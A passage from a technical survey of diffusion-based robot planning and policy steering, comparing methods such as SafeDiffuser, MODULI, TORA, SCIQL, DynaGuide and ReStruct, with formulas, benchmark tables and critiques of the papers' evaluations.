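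Feng and colleagues conclude that the tree is always less likely to choose a defective plan than a single sample is to be defective. But the tree can choose a defect that fewer than half of the plans share. If 4 of 10 plans cross a wall at the same place, 3 pass it on the left and 3 on the right, the tree chooses the path through the wall. The approximation is also poor for small numbers of plans. With two plans and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the formula gives 27%, although the chance that at least one of the two is defective is 51%. And if the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, sampling more plans only makes the tree more likely to choose that mistake.

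In practice, using more plans raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 74.0 with one new plan per decision to 82.6 with 32 and 86.9 with 512. The table compares voting with the two methods that change the denoising. Gap guidance includes the penalty, and all the figures are average scores.

| Method | Extra training | Locomotion | Mazes, fixed goal | Mazes, random goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
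| Diffuser alone | none | 77.5 | 119.5 | 129.4 |
| Restoration gap guidance | 35 to 58 hours | 81.6 | 128.5 | 136.4 |
| Trajectory Aggregation Tree | none | 81.3 | 126.2 | 136.2 |
| Local projection | none | 82.8 | 136.3 | 138.9 |

On locomotion, the three remedies score within 1.5 points of one another. Projection clearly leads in the fixed-goal mazes, and much of its lead comes from the largest maze. In that maze, Lee and Choi used plans of 256 time steps, while Lee and colleagues used 384, so the shorter plans may explain part of the difference. The remedies can also be combined, and adding the tree to gap guidance without the penalty raised the locomotion average from 81.2 to 84.0.

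### Searching for plans that meet a new objective

Voting can't find a solution that the planner rarely generates. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) addresses this with a search that uses a trained planner and a scoring function written at run time.

1. Find out which entries of the state affect the score. When a robot arm has to stack blocks, these are the positions of the blocks, while the joint angles have no direct effect.
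2. Generate a batch of complete plans, and push the entries that don't affect the score apart so that the plans differ. The gradient of the score can steer the remaining entries at the same time.
3. Cut each plan at a random point, keep the part before the cut, add some noise to the rest, and denoise it again with guidance.
4. Score all the original and revised plans, and choose the best one.

Jeon and colleagues tested the search on objectives the planner had not been trained for. In one task, an agent in a maze had to pick up gold that lay off the shortest path to its goal. With fixed goals, Diffuser averaged 6.8, the Trajectory Aggregation Tree averaged 10.8, and choosing the best of many guided plans averaged 21.1. The tree-guided search averaged 43.7, even though the Trajectory Aggregation Tree and the best-of-many method sampled twice as many plans in each round as it did.

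In another task, a robot arm had to decide where to place four blocks. A wide area gave a small reward, and a narrow area elsewhere gave a large one. Guidance usually led to the wide area. The tree-guided search scored 66.8, compared with 35.7 for choosing the best of many plans. Most of this advantage came from revising the plans in step 3. Without that step the score fell to 35.5, but it fell only to 66.6 when the plans were not pushed apart. The search took 18.3 seconds per plan, compared with 16.7 for Diffuser. It helped little where good solutions were easier to find. On an ordinary stacking task, it scored 61.2, compared with 59.9 for choosing the best of many plans.

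Pushing plans apart can make them infeasible, and the second round of denoising is meant to repair them. But the final choice depends only on the score, so a plan that scores well by taking an impossible shortcut can still be chosen. A restoration gap test before that choice might catch such plans.

The search could use a model of attribute strength as its scoring function. But such a model takes the whole state as input, so nearly every entry would affect the score, leaving little for step 2 to push apart. Judging by the block-placing task, this might not matter much.

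### Enforcing hard limits

Making violations rare isn't enough when one could injure someone. In *SafeDiffuser*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) build limits into the denoising with barrier functions from control theory. A barrier function $b(\tau)$ is positive when the plan $\tau$ is safe and negative when it isn't. For a round obstacle, it can be the distance from a planned position to the obstacle's center minus the obstacle's radius.

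The method treats denoising as a movement of the plan with velocity $u$. At each step, a small optimization program picks the velocity closest to the one the planner wants that also satisfies

$$\nabla b(\tau)\cdot u+\kappa\,b(\tau)\ge 0$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With $\kappa=1$, a planned position 0.5 outside the obstacle can approach it at a speed of at most 0.5, and a position 0.1 outside at a speed of at most 0.1, so neither ever reaches the edge. A position 0.5 inside has to move outward at a speed of at least 0.5. With a large enough $\kappa$ and a small safety margin, it gets out before denoising ends.

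This provides a guarantee that constraint labels and penalties lack, but the guarantee covers only what the barrier function describes. That function is easy to write for an obstacle of known shape but hard to write for a requirement like "don't fall". If the function checks each planned position separately, two consecutive positions can lie on opposite sides of a thin wall and both count as safe. The robot can also stray from a safe plan while executing it.

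The limits can also damage the plan. One position may get stuck at the edge of an obstacle while neighboring positions go around the other side, which leaves a jump in the path. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, and two of their three variants loosen the limits early in denoising to avoid it.

Projection methods replace an unsafe plan with the closest one that satisfies every limit. This works well when any weighted average of two allowed plans is also allowed, as with a speed limit. But around an obstacle, the closest allowed position may be to the left at one time step and to the right at the next, so correcting positions one at a time can produce a path that jumps from one side to the other. Correcting the whole path together avoids this but is much harder to compute.

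*Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (August 2026) reports that strong safety gradients can make a trajectory kinematically infeasible, meaning that the robot can't follow it. For example, suppose a robot moves in a straight line and its planned positions are 0.1 seconds apart. To avoid an obstacle, a safety gradient moves one position 0.2 meters sideways and leaves its neighbors in place. The robot would have to move sideways at 2 meters per second, then immediately return at the same speed. Few robots could reverse that quickly, because it takes an acceleration of 40 meters per second squared, about four times that of gravity.

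### When a repair undoes the request

Restoration gap guidance, local projection and the Trajectory Aggregation Tree all favor plans that resemble recorded or frequently generated behavior. This does little harm in a maze, where good routes usually resemble recorded ones. But a user who customizes a robot's behavior may want something rare in the recordings, and a repair can remove it as if it were an error. In the earlier example, a plan at speed 1.8 has a large restoration gap, so gap guidance would slow it down even if the user had asked for that speed and the robot could reach it.

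Voting has the same effect when only some of the plans follow a request. If 3 of 10 plans show the unusual gait a user asked for and 7 show an ordinary walk, the tree executes the ordinary walk. AlignDiff, which selects plans by attribute strength, would choose one of the three.

The effect of local projection depends on how the neighbors differ. If they walk at different speeds, projection probably keeps speed as one of its directions, so the plan can remain faster than all of them. If they all walk evenly on both legs, projection would remove most of a requested limp.

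Lee and Choi acknowledge that staying close to the data may restrict new behavior, but their small maze experiment suggests that projection can preserve rare behavior if similar recordings exist. When they added guidance toward rarely used paths, the planner found shortcuts that Diffuser had missed but also produced plans that crossed walls. With projection, it kept feasible shortcuts and avoided the walls. The evidence consists of a few pictures.

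None of the papers that introduced these repairs tested them on human-judged attributes. Lee and colleagues, Lee and Choi, and Feng and colleagues measured returns and performance on navigation and block tasks, and Jeon and colleagues measured performance on new navigation and block tasks. *SafeDiffuser* covers mazes, walking robots and a robot arm, with limits written as formulas. It is therefore unknown how closely a repaired plan would still match a requested level of humanness or a particular stride.

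AlignDiff's labels could make the repairs less likely to undo the behavior a user requested. The restoration test could denoise with the user's target and mask, so that it compares a fast plan with other fast behavior. Local projection could search only among recordings whose attribute strengths are close to the target. Neither change would help much with attribute combinations absent from the recordings, because there would be no similar behavior to compare the plan with.

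## Requests that conflict: several objectives or attributes at once

A walking robot can't move as fast as possible while using as little energy as possible, and it can't crawl as fast as it runs. When two parts of a request conflict like this, the planner has to give something up, and what it gives up depends largely on the form of the request.

### Strengths and weights

A user of AlignDiff requests attribute strengths, such as a speed of 0.8 and a torso height of 0.3. The recorded gaits may include examples of each strength but none that has both. AlignDiff then has to miss at least one target, and its squared distance weights an error of 0.1 in speed the same as an error of 0.1 in height. The mask lets the user drop an attribute, but not specify that speed matters twice as much as height.

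The alternative is to ask for weights, such as 70% speed and 30% energy saving. Write $J_k(\tau)$ for the return of trajectory $\tau$ on objective $k$ and $\lambda_k$ for the weight of that objective, with weights that add up to one. The planner looks for the behavior with the highest weighted return,

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,J_k(\tau)$$

Some possible behavior always has the highest weighted sum, so weights always define a compromise, but the user can't tell from the weights where it will lie. Suppose a sprint earns 2,000 for speed and 20 for energy saving, while a walk earns 1,000 and 100. A user who gives energy saving a weight of 90% and speed 10% still gets the sprint, which scores 218 against 190 for the walk, because speed happens to be measured in larger numbers.

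Some compromises also cannot be reached with any choice of weights. Suppose three gaits have returns of (10, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 10) on two objectives. With equal weights they score 6, 5 and 6. The middle gait scores higher than the first only if the first objective's weight is below 0.375, and higher than the last only if that weight is above 0.625, so no weights select it. Asking for a return of 5 on each objective would select it directly.

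### The Pareto front and hypervolume

One behavior dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the behaviors that no other behavior dominates. Suppose a fast gait scores 4 for speed and 1 for energy saving, while an efficient gait scores 2 and 3. Neither dominates the other, so both are on the front. A gait that scores 1 on both objectives is not on the front, because the other two dominate it.

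Researchers usually summarize a front by its hypervolume, the size of the region between a fixed reference point and the front. With the reference point at (0, 0), the fast gait covers a rectangle of area 4 × 1 and the economical gait covers one of area 2 × 3. The rectangles overlap in an area of 2 × 1, so the hypervolume is 4 + 6 − 2 = 8. Adding a gait with scores of (3, 2) would raise it to 9.

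Hypervolume increases with better returns and a wider choice of compromises, but it is a poor test of customization because it doesn't measure whether each user gets the compromise they asked for. An agent that ignores the weights and always earns (3, 3) has a hypervolume of 9, more than the agent with two gaits. An agent that gives the fast gait to users who want to save energy, and the economical one to users in a hurry, still scores 8.

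### One planner that takes weights as input

*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng et al., 2024) conditions a single diffusion planner on the weights. The paper tests it on D4MORL, a benchmark from the PEDA project, which also supplied AlignDiff's Hopper agents. D4MORL has five simulated robots with two conflicting objectives each, such as speed and energy saving, and a version of the Hopper with three. The recordings come from agents trained for many different weightings, so each one includes the weights its agent was trained for. The "expert" recordings show these agents at their best, and the "amateur" ones include disturbed behavior.

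MODULI also receives a return label for each objective, which someone has to choose at run time. If the labels run from 0 to 1 across the whole dataset, setting them all to 1 combines the speed of the fastest recording with the economy of the most economical one, and no recording has both. Yuan and colleagues therefore rescale each recording's returns relative only to recordings made for nearly the same weights (within 0.001 for two objectives). A label of 1 for every objective then means roughly "as good as the best recordings with these weights". On expert data, the rescaling raised the Walker's hypervolume from 2.70 to 5.20 million and the Hopper's from 14.8 to 20.7 million.

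Another variant used a network to predict the best achievable return for any weights. It did about as well on expert recordings but slightly worse on amateur ones, which contain few good examples to learn from.

The strongest competitor is a version of RvS, the small return-conditioned network, that also takes the weights as input. It is similar in size to MODULI (8.6 million parameters against about 11 million), so the comparison is fairer than the ones in the AlignDiff paper. On the six expert datasets, MODULI's hypervolume is between 0% and 4.4% higher. The diffusion planner helps more on the flawed recordings in the amateur datasets, where the difference ranges from 0.2% in favor of RvS to 20% in favor of MODULI, with the largest gaps on the two Hopper tasks and the Swimmer.

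MODULI uses a guidance scale of 1.5, but the formulas in the paper's text and published algorithm follow different conventions, so the weight $\omega$ could be either 1.5 or 2.5.

### Weights missing from the recordings

When a user asks for weights that the recordings don't cover, the planner tends to fall back on the closest familiar behavior. Yuan and colleagues try to correct this with sliding guidance. After training the planner, they freeze it and train a second network of the same design, the slider, to predict how the planner's output changes with the weights:

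$$\epsilon_{\text{slide}}(\tau^i,i,\lambda)\approx\frac{\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i,\lambda+\Delta)-\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i,i,\lambda-\Delta)}{2\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is a small random change of at most 0.001. (Both networks also receive the return labels, which the formula leaves out.) To plan for missing weights, the program does the following:

1. Find the closest weights in the dataset and measure the gap to the requested ones.
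2. Start denoising with the recorded weights as input.
3. At each denoising step, move the input a little closer to the requested weights, and add the slider's output times a share of the gap to the predicted noise.

The paper's text and its algorithm define that share differently. In the text, each step adds the slider's output times the whole gap, but the algorithm divides the gap by the number of steps. With MODULI's 10 steps, this makes the push ten times weaker.

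Sliding guidance continues a trend, so if the Swimmer's movements get larger as speed gains weight, the slider makes them larger still. This works as long as the trend holds, but it can't account for a robot having to switch from walking to running at some point beyond the data. The slope is also harder to learn than the noise. With $\Delta=0.001$, an error of 0.001 in the difference between the two predictions becomes an error of 0.5 in the slope.

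To test this, Yuan and colleagues sorted the recordings by the weight of one objective and removed 30% of them, either by cutting three gaps in the middle of the range or by taking 15% from each end. For the missing weights only, they also measured return deviation, for which lower values are better. It is the average squared distance between the returns an agent earns and the best returns for those weights, as predicted by a network trained on the complete expert data.

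The table gives the results for expert recordings with both ends missing.

| Robot | Hypervolume, MODULI | Hypervolume, RvS | Return deviation, MODULI | Return deviation, RvS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.36 million | 6.06 million | 250 | 370 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.76 million | 5.46 million | 170 | 290 |
| Hopper | 20.4 million | 19.8 million | 2,420 | 1,370 |
| Swimmer | 32,100 | 31,000 | 10 | 39 |
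| Walker | 5.10 million | 4.85 million | 280 | 1,450 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 33.7 billion | 33.2 billion | 2,380 | 2,240 |

MODULI has the higher hypervolume on all six robots and loses only 0.5% to 6% compared with training on complete data. But on the two Hopper tasks its return deviation is also higher, nearly twice that of RvS with two objectives. MODULI therefore offers a slightly better set of compromises overall but serves users whose weights are missing from the data less well, which hypervolume does not measure. When the missing weights are in the middle of the range, MODULI has the lowest return deviation on all six expert datasets (220 against 1,100 for RvS on the two-objective Hopper). Filling a gap between known behaviors seems easier than going beyond them.

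In an ablation on nine tasks with missing ends, the slider improved both measures in most cases. The charts don't give exact values. Yuan and colleagues say the front extends only slightly beyond the data.

### One planner per objective

MODULI needs recordings labeled with weights. Those are available when a researcher trained the agents, but few people could say that their last drive was 63% about speed. Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *TORA*, avoid weights during training altogether:

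1. Train a diffusion planner on all the recordings, without any labels. This is the reference planner.
2. For each objective, pick random pairs of recorded segments and mark the one with the higher return on that objective.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the reference planner on the pairs for each objective, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the preferred segment more probable relative to the reference planner and the other segment less probable.
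4. At run time, run all the copies on the same noisy plan and add their noise predictions, each multiplied by the user's weight.

An inverse dynamics model then supplies the actions. An objective the user doesn't care about gets a weight of zero, and a new objective requires one more fine-tuned copy but no change to the others. All the experiments balance two goals, so they don't test how well the method works with more.

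A program uses rewards to choose the preferred segment in each pair, but DPO requires only the pairs, so human judgments would also work. For instance, one could fine-tune a copy of the model on comparisons of humanness. The user could then increase or decrease the emphasis on humanness, but couldn't request a specific level, such as 0.6.

The method rests on a proposition about the best distribution of trajectories. Li and colleagues define it as the one with the highest expected weighted return, minus a penalty for departing from the reference planner. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a single objective $k$, the solution is

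$$p_k(\tau)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{J_k(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference planner. Raise each of these to the power of its weight and multiply them. Since the weights add up to one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ appears exactly once in the product:

$$\prod_k p_k(\tau)^{\lambda_k}\propto p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{\sum_k\lambda_k J_k(\tau)/\beta}$$

The right side is the best distribution for the weighted return. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the proposition:

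$$\nabla\log p^*(\tau)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,\nabla\log p_k(\tau)$$

The score for any compromise is therefore the weighted sum of the scores for the separate objectives, and the noise predictions supply those scores.

In practice, the weights have a less definite meaning than in the proposition. DPO learns only from which of two segments has the higher return, so $J_k$ is whatever hidden score best explains those comparisons. Because the program's comparisons are always consistent, the size of that score depends on how long and how strongly each copy is trained, much as the gap in strength between two clips does in AlignDiff's model when all workers agree. If the copy for speed has moved further from the reference than the copy for energy saving, equal weights will favor speed.

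### Why adding noise predictions is only approximate

The proposition is exact for finished trajectories, but the planner adds predictions for noisy ones. As with guidance toward a high return, the correct push at noise level $i$ is the gradient of

$$\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\sum_k\lambda_kJ_k(\tau^0)/\beta}\mid\tau^i\right]$$

where the average covers the clean plans that the noisy one could become under the reference planner. Adding separate predictions gives the gradient of a different quantity,

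$$\sum_k\lambda_k\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{J_k(\tau^0)/\beta}\mid\tau^i\right]$$

The correct version scores each possible plan on the compromise between objectives, then averages the scores. The sum averages each objective separately, so a noisy plan can score well on speed because of one possible outcome and on energy saving because of another.

Suppose the weights are equal and $\beta=1$. One noisy plan is equally likely to become a sprint with returns of (4, 0) or a slow walk with returns of (0, 4). Its correct value is 2, the weighted return of either outcome, but summing the predictions gives $\log\frac{e^4+1}{2}\approx3.3$. Another noisy plan will certainly become a brisk walk with returns of (2.5, 2.5), and both formulas give it 2.5. Correct guidance therefore favors the brisk walk, which is the better compromise, while the summed predictions favor the first plan, which has to end as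 a sprint or a slow walk.

The error disappears as the noise does, but by then the main features of the plan are usually fixed. One remedy is to do extra computation at each noise level. The algorithm in *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition* (2023) proposes small random changes to a noisy sample and accepts or rejects each one based on an estimate of how much it raises the sample's probability under the combined model. TORA's published algorithm has no such step. Decision Diffuser's way of combining constraints and skills has the same weakness.

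### How well the summed planners perform

Li and colleagues tested TORA on the expert recordings of four D4MORL robots, with 501 pairs of weights for each. The table's second column gives the best result among four competing methods also trained without weights. The last two columns give Yuan and colleagues' results for methods trained with weights. All figures are hypervolumes, in units of 10,000 for the Swimmer and 1,000,000 for the others.

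| Robot | Best competitor without weights | TORA | MODULI, with weights | RvS, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.52 | 6.21 | 6.39 | 6.36 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.59 | 5.71 | 5.79 | 5.78 |
| Swimmer | 3.19 | 3.17 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Walker | 5.10 | 5.16 | 5.20 | 5.14 |

The Ant is the only agent on which TORA clearly beats the methods trained without weights. Its lead on the HalfCheetah is smaller than its own margin of error (±0.19), and it is slightly behind on the Swimmer.

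Li and colleagues plot their own comparison with MODULI and find largely similar fronts, with a slight drop on the Ant. They attribute the drop to MODULI having trained on weights close or identical to those in the test. In the published numbers, TORA trails MODULI by 1% to 3% on all four robots. Such small differences are uncertain because the numbers come from separate experiments and may use different reference points. Still, a loss of this size would be a small drawback compared with the benefit of not having to label any recordings with weights.

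The same team also applied TORA to six tasks in which a simulated ball, car or drone has to earn reward while limiting a safety cost, for instance from leaving a permitted area. TORA's average cost was below the safety limit of 1 on all six tasks, but this is little evidence of its safety, because Li and colleagues ran the agent with various weights for reward and cost, then reported the weights that kept the cost under the limit and earned the most reward. A user who followed this procedure with a real drone would have to let it break the limit to find out which weights are safe. On one of the ball tasks, the cost was 0.92 ± 0.22, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit even with the chosen weights.

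OASIS, which uses a diffusion model to generate safe training data for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, also stayed below the limit of 1 on every task. On one drone task, OASIS earned a reward of 0.60, compared with 0.16 for TORA. On three of the six tasks, TORA matched or exceeded the reward of every other safe method.

A user who sets a cost limit is requesting a particular strength, because they care about the level of cost and not how it trades off against other objectives. They can tune weights until the cost is low enough, but they can't specify the limit itself with weights.

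### Style first, reward second

Petitbois and colleagues settle conflicts by putting style before reward. Their agent should match the requested style and, among the ways of doing so, earn as much reward as possible. For example, a crawling robot should crawl as fast as it can without standing up. They decided against weighting the two objectives or setting a minimum level of style because the best achievable level differs between styles, so no single threshold would suit them all.

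SCIQL adapts IQL to train a policy that outputs an action directly from the current state and the requested style. The paper does not describe it as a diffusion model. The hand-coded labels have only a few classes, such as slow, medium and fast. For the walking robots, the labeled windows cover little more than a single moment, which is long enough to identify speed or torso height but not a limp.

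A requested style is difficult to follow once the robot has left it. If the robot trips while running, it may end up in a position that never occurs in recordings labeled "fast", and a policy that imitates those recordings has no example to follow. SCIQL instead learns a value for each combination of state, action and style that estimates how much of the future the robot will spend in that style. During training, it pairs each recorded action with randomly chosen styles. Getting up from the floor is slow, but it receives a high value for "fast" because it makes running possible later.

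To combine style and reward, Petitbois and colleagues use advantages, which measure how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do in that state. With $A_s$ for the style advantage and $A_r$ for the reward advantage, the policy imitates recorded actions more strongly the higher their value of

$$A_s+\frac{1}{1+e^{-A_s}}\,A_r$$

The fraction is close to 1 when an action helps the style and close to 0 when it harms it. Suppose a crawling robot could stand up and run, with a style advantage of $A_s=-2$ and a reward advantage of $A_r=5$. A plain sum would give this action a score of 3. The fraction shrinks the reward term to 0.6, so the score is −1.4, and an action that keeps crawling, with both advantages at 0, scores higher. A reward advantage above about 17 would still outweigh the loss of style, but scaling the two advantages to similar sizes makes this unlikely.

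Petitbois and colleagues measured style as the share of time steps that had the requested label, and reward on a scale up to 100. The table gives both as style / reward. The main competitor is SORL, an earlier method for stylized behavior that they adapted to their labels. The table shows it at a setting that gives reward moderate importance.

| Recordings | SCIQL, style only | SCIQL with gate | SORL |
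|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, one gait per recording | 78.0 / 47.6 | 78.1 / 56.5 | 44.4 / 72.8 |
| HalfCheetah, gait changes within recordings | 78.9 / 50.6 | 77.8 / 58.0 | 37.0 / 79.0 |
| HalfCheetah, short segments | 78.0 / 47.0 | 60.8 / 70.0 | 41.1 / 81.3 |
| Humanoid, starts lying down | 83.5 / 11.0 | 90.8 / 15.9 | 25.4 / 29.7 |

On three of these four datasets, the gate raises the reward with almost no loss of style. SORL earns more reward by giving up much of the style. A score of 78 is better than it looks, because the average includes the height of each foot, which has to change as the robot runs, as well as attributes that the robot can hold steady. With one gait per recording, SCIQL matched the requested speed 96% of the time and the requested torso angle 99% of the time.

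The gate fails when the recordings consist of short segments. For requests about speed, reward rose from 47.2 to 78.7, but the match fell from 96.3% to 47.6%, not far above the 33.3% of an agent that ignores the request. Petitbois and colleagues report the drop but don't explain it.

The humanoid task comes closest to testing recovery, because the humanoid has to get up before it can move fast. Under SCIQL, it moved at the requested speed in 83.7% of time steps, even without the gate. No competing method exceeded 35%, which is about the rate expected if the request were ignored.

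SCIQL also tolerates mistakes in the labels. With 60% of the speed and angle labels randomly replaced with wrong ones, it still followed requests better than competing methods did with correct labels. Its performance collapsed once more than two thirds of the labels were wrong. With three classes, the right label is no longer the most common one past that point. Human mistakes are rarely spread this evenly across the wrong labels, and value learning can't correct a mistake that most people share.

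### Whether this takes a diffusion model

Petitbois and colleagues' results with SCIQL show that an agent can hold a style, return to it from an awkward position and pursue reward at the same time without generating trajectories. For the HalfCheetah, a policy with two layers of 256 units was enough. They didn't compare SCIQL with a diffusion planner, so their results can't show which approach is better.

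SCIQL handles one attribute at a time, so it can't take a request for both a certain speed and a certain torso height. Its three speed classes are also much coarser than AlignDiff's 100 levels. Petitbois and colleagues leave to future work both handling several attributes at once and adding new styles without retraining.

Handling several objectives at run time doesn't require diffusion either. RvS takes their weights as an ordinary input and nearly matches MODULI on clean, complete recordings. TORA's method of adding up separately trained planners is more specific to diffusion models, because a noise prediction is a score and scores can be added. However, Li and colleagues didn't test whether combining non-diffusion policies at run time, each trained for one objective, would give similar results. All the results for MODULI, TORA and SCIQL come from computed rewards or programmed labels.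 The most useful missing experiment for customization would give a value-learning policy and a diffusion planner the same conflicting attribute requests and have people judge the results.

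## Customizing diffusion policies, and behavior absent from the training data

A diffusion policy generates only the next few actions, not the rest of the task. In one simulated test of a large robot policy, each sample covered 10 time steps, the robot executed 5 of them before sampling again, and a task could last 300 steps. A sample that short may show how fast the arm is about to move, but not how long the task will take or how high the arm will eventually lift an object.

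The steering signal must therefore come from elsewhere. One source is a second network that predicts the outcome of the actions. If someone asks the agent to finish sooner, this network could estimate the time left until success, which *QPILOTS* (2026) lists among the signals used in earlier work. Another source is a vision-language model, which takes images and text. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), such a model outlines the expected movement once, at the start of the task. A program then repeatedly samples five short action sequences and executes the one that best fits the outline.

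A person can also intervene directly. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) inserts a user's input into the policy's output as actions and lets the policy complete the sequence, although that policy generates actions one after another instead of denoising them. Finally, the policy can train on people's judgments of complete runs, but this changes its weights for each new preference, so it isn't zero-shot customization.

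### Predicting what an action leads to

*DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) lets users request behavior by providing images of outcomes they want, such as an open drawer, and optionally images of outcomes to avoid. A separate dynamics model uses the current camera image and a proposed action sequence to predict what the camera will see much later, possibly at the end of the task. The prediction is a list of numbers in the format that DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, produces for images, so a program can measure its distance from each of the user's images.

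Let $\hat z$ be the predicted outcome, $z_i^+$ the wanted outcomes and $z_j^-$ the unwanted ones. DynaGuide follows the gradient of

$$\log\sum_i e^{-\|z_i^+-\hat z\|^2/\sigma}\;-\;\log\sum_j e^{-\|z_j^--\hat z\|^2/\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant. The first term pulls mainly toward the nearest wanted outcome. If two wanted outcomes lie at squared distances of 1 and 4 and $\sigma=1$, the nearer one gets 95% of the weight. A plain average of the two would pull toward a point between them, which might not match any real outcome.

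Only the dynamics model needs training, and it learns from ordinary recordings of robots handling objects. Du and Song tested DynaGuide in CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, switches and colored blocks. When they asked for a particular action on a fixed part of the desk, the robot did it in 70% of trials on average, 8.7 times as often as without steering. A policy trained with goal images as input was almost perfect on this test, so it is the better choice when the designer knows the requests in advance. But when the goal images showed the drawer in the right position and everything else in random places, that policy succeeded less than 10% of the time, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times as well.

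Du and Song also removed most examples of turning on a switch from the policy's training data. With 1% of the examples left, DynaGuide still got the robot to turn on the switch in 40% of trials, more often than using the same dynamics model to choose the best of several samples did. On a real arm, it made a publicly available policy pick up the cup of the requested color in 72.5% of trials and find a red cup behind a gray one in 80%.

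The most ambitious test was to steer the same policy, trained only on arranging cups, toward touching a computer mouse. The dynamics model had trained on recordings that included mice. Steering doubled the number of times the robot interacted with the mouse, though it still interacted with the cup more often. Reaching for a mouse is much like reaching for a cup, so the result is better evidence that steering can direct a policy to new targets than that it can produce new kinds of movement.

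Du and Song acknowledge that it is difficult to specify how the robot should reach an outcome. A picture of a cup on a saucer looks the same whether the arm moved gently or jerkily, so this kind of request cannot specify most of the attributes that AlignDiff handles.

### Predicting success

In *PPGuide*, Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026) steer a policy away from its own mistakes. They run versions of the policy from several stages of its training and record which runs succeed. One network learns to predict a run's outcome from its short segments and gives each segment a weight. Segments with a large weight are labeled relevant to success or to failure, depending on how the run ended, and the rest are labeled irrelevant. A second, smaller network learns to recognize these three types. During denoising, its gradients push actions toward the type relevant to success and, much more strongly, away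 from the type relevant to failure.

The published formula has both signs reversed. It adds the gradient for success to the predicted noise, and denoising then subtracts that noise. Performance improved, so the code presumably uses the correct signs.

Across eight simulated tasks and two versions of the policy, average success rose from 48% to 53%. Success rates rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in one. All the rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 trials each and a margin of error of up to 14 points, so the gain on any single task is weak evidence. The consistency across comparisons is more convincing, although Wang and colleagues report the best results from a search over settings, which inflates the gains.

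PPGuide handles only one preference, that the task should succeed. A user could in principle mark each run as liked or disliked instead, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. Because the method looks for a few decisive segments, it might work for a preference that depends on a few moments, such as how gently the robot releases a glass. It would probably work less well for gracefulness, which is spread over the whole movement. The method also needs both liked and disliked runs, so if the user likes none of the recorded runs, the network has nothing to steer toward.

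### Scores written by a vision-language model

*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lets users make requests in words and requires no new training. A vision-language model writes the rule for scoring actions but doesn't score them itself.

1. The model picks out the objects that matter for the instruction. Other pretrained networks locate them and reduce them to a few points in three-dimensional space.
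2. The model divides the task into stages and writes a short program for each stage that scores an action sequence, for example by its distance from a cup.
3. The gradient of that score steers the denoising. The sampler also copies high-scoring samples and drops low-scoring ones.
4. Once the score passes a threshold, the system moves on to the next stage.

On the CALVIN desk, this method succeeded in 94% of trials with the movable blocks and 87% with the fixed parts, about 15 to 25 percentage points more than earlier steering methods, including DynaGuide. Liu and colleagues also steered PI0.5, a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. On a benchmark that moves objects or changes the instructions, its average success rate rose from 23.7% to 36.8%. On a real arm, they asked for a mug the policy had never seen, and the score rose from 0% to 40%. This score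 counts a correct grasp as half a success, so the 40% may include trials in which the robot never put the mug in the right place.

These requests specify which object to use and where to put it. A program could also express some preferences about how the robot acts, such as keeping a cup away from a laptop. For "gracefully", the vision-language model would have to define the word and find a way to measure it in a short action sequence. Scores that conflict also need to be ranked or weighted. The method in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) applies several costs to a frozen policy in a fixed order of priority.

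VLS adjusts its guidance scale as the task proceeds. The largest allowed scale is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-R/R_0)}}$$

where $R$ is the latest score and $R_0$ is the first score in the same stage. If scores are positive, the push weakens as the robot improves. But a program that scores actions by distance may well return negative numbers. If the score improves from −0.4 to −0.2, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.5 and the push becomes stronger just as the robot gets close.

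### Changing the structure of the task

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, change the order in which a robot does things. Their method, ReStruct, doesn't work with an ordinary diffusion policy. It needs a policy with two parts, both learned from demonstrations. One is a state machine whose states are phases of the task, such as reaching and grasping. The other is a controller network that produces the actions within each phase. Given a request such as "pick up the red cube first", ReStruct does the following:

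1. A vision-language model translates the request into a formula about the order of events. If necessary, it splits a phase such as "pick up" into "pick up red" and "pick up blue".
2. A program combines the formula with the state machine and removes every sequence of phases that violates the request.
3. The program replays a sample of the demonstrations through the new state machine, discards those that violate the request, and stores the actions from the rest at the transitions where they occurred.
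4. At each time step, the controller computes a weighted average of the stored actions, corrects it for the current situation, and limits the result to the range of the stored actions.

A new request requires no further training, but the policy must have been trained in this two-part form. Converting other kinds of policies to this form reduces their performance, according to Pan and colleagues.

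In simulation, ReStruct completed the task as requested in 70.9% of trials, averaged over five preferences, such as which cube goes on top or which end of a peg goes into a hole. The best alternative, which was trained only on demonstrations that met the request, averaged 39.4%. PI0.5 averaged 33.7% when it received the request as part of its instruction. On a real robot, ReStruct averaged 92.5%. In one of the real tasks, the robot had to carry a teapot without passing close to a power strip. ReStruct succeeded in all 32 trials, while PI0.5 succeeded in 18.8%. The demonstrations included paths both near the strip and far from it.

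### Does ReStruct go beyond the policy's existing actions?

According to Pan and colleagues, DynaGuide and similar methods "steer within the action distribution", while genuine steering requires going beyond it. They say this limits these methods to preferences that can be expressed as a gradient or a test on samples.

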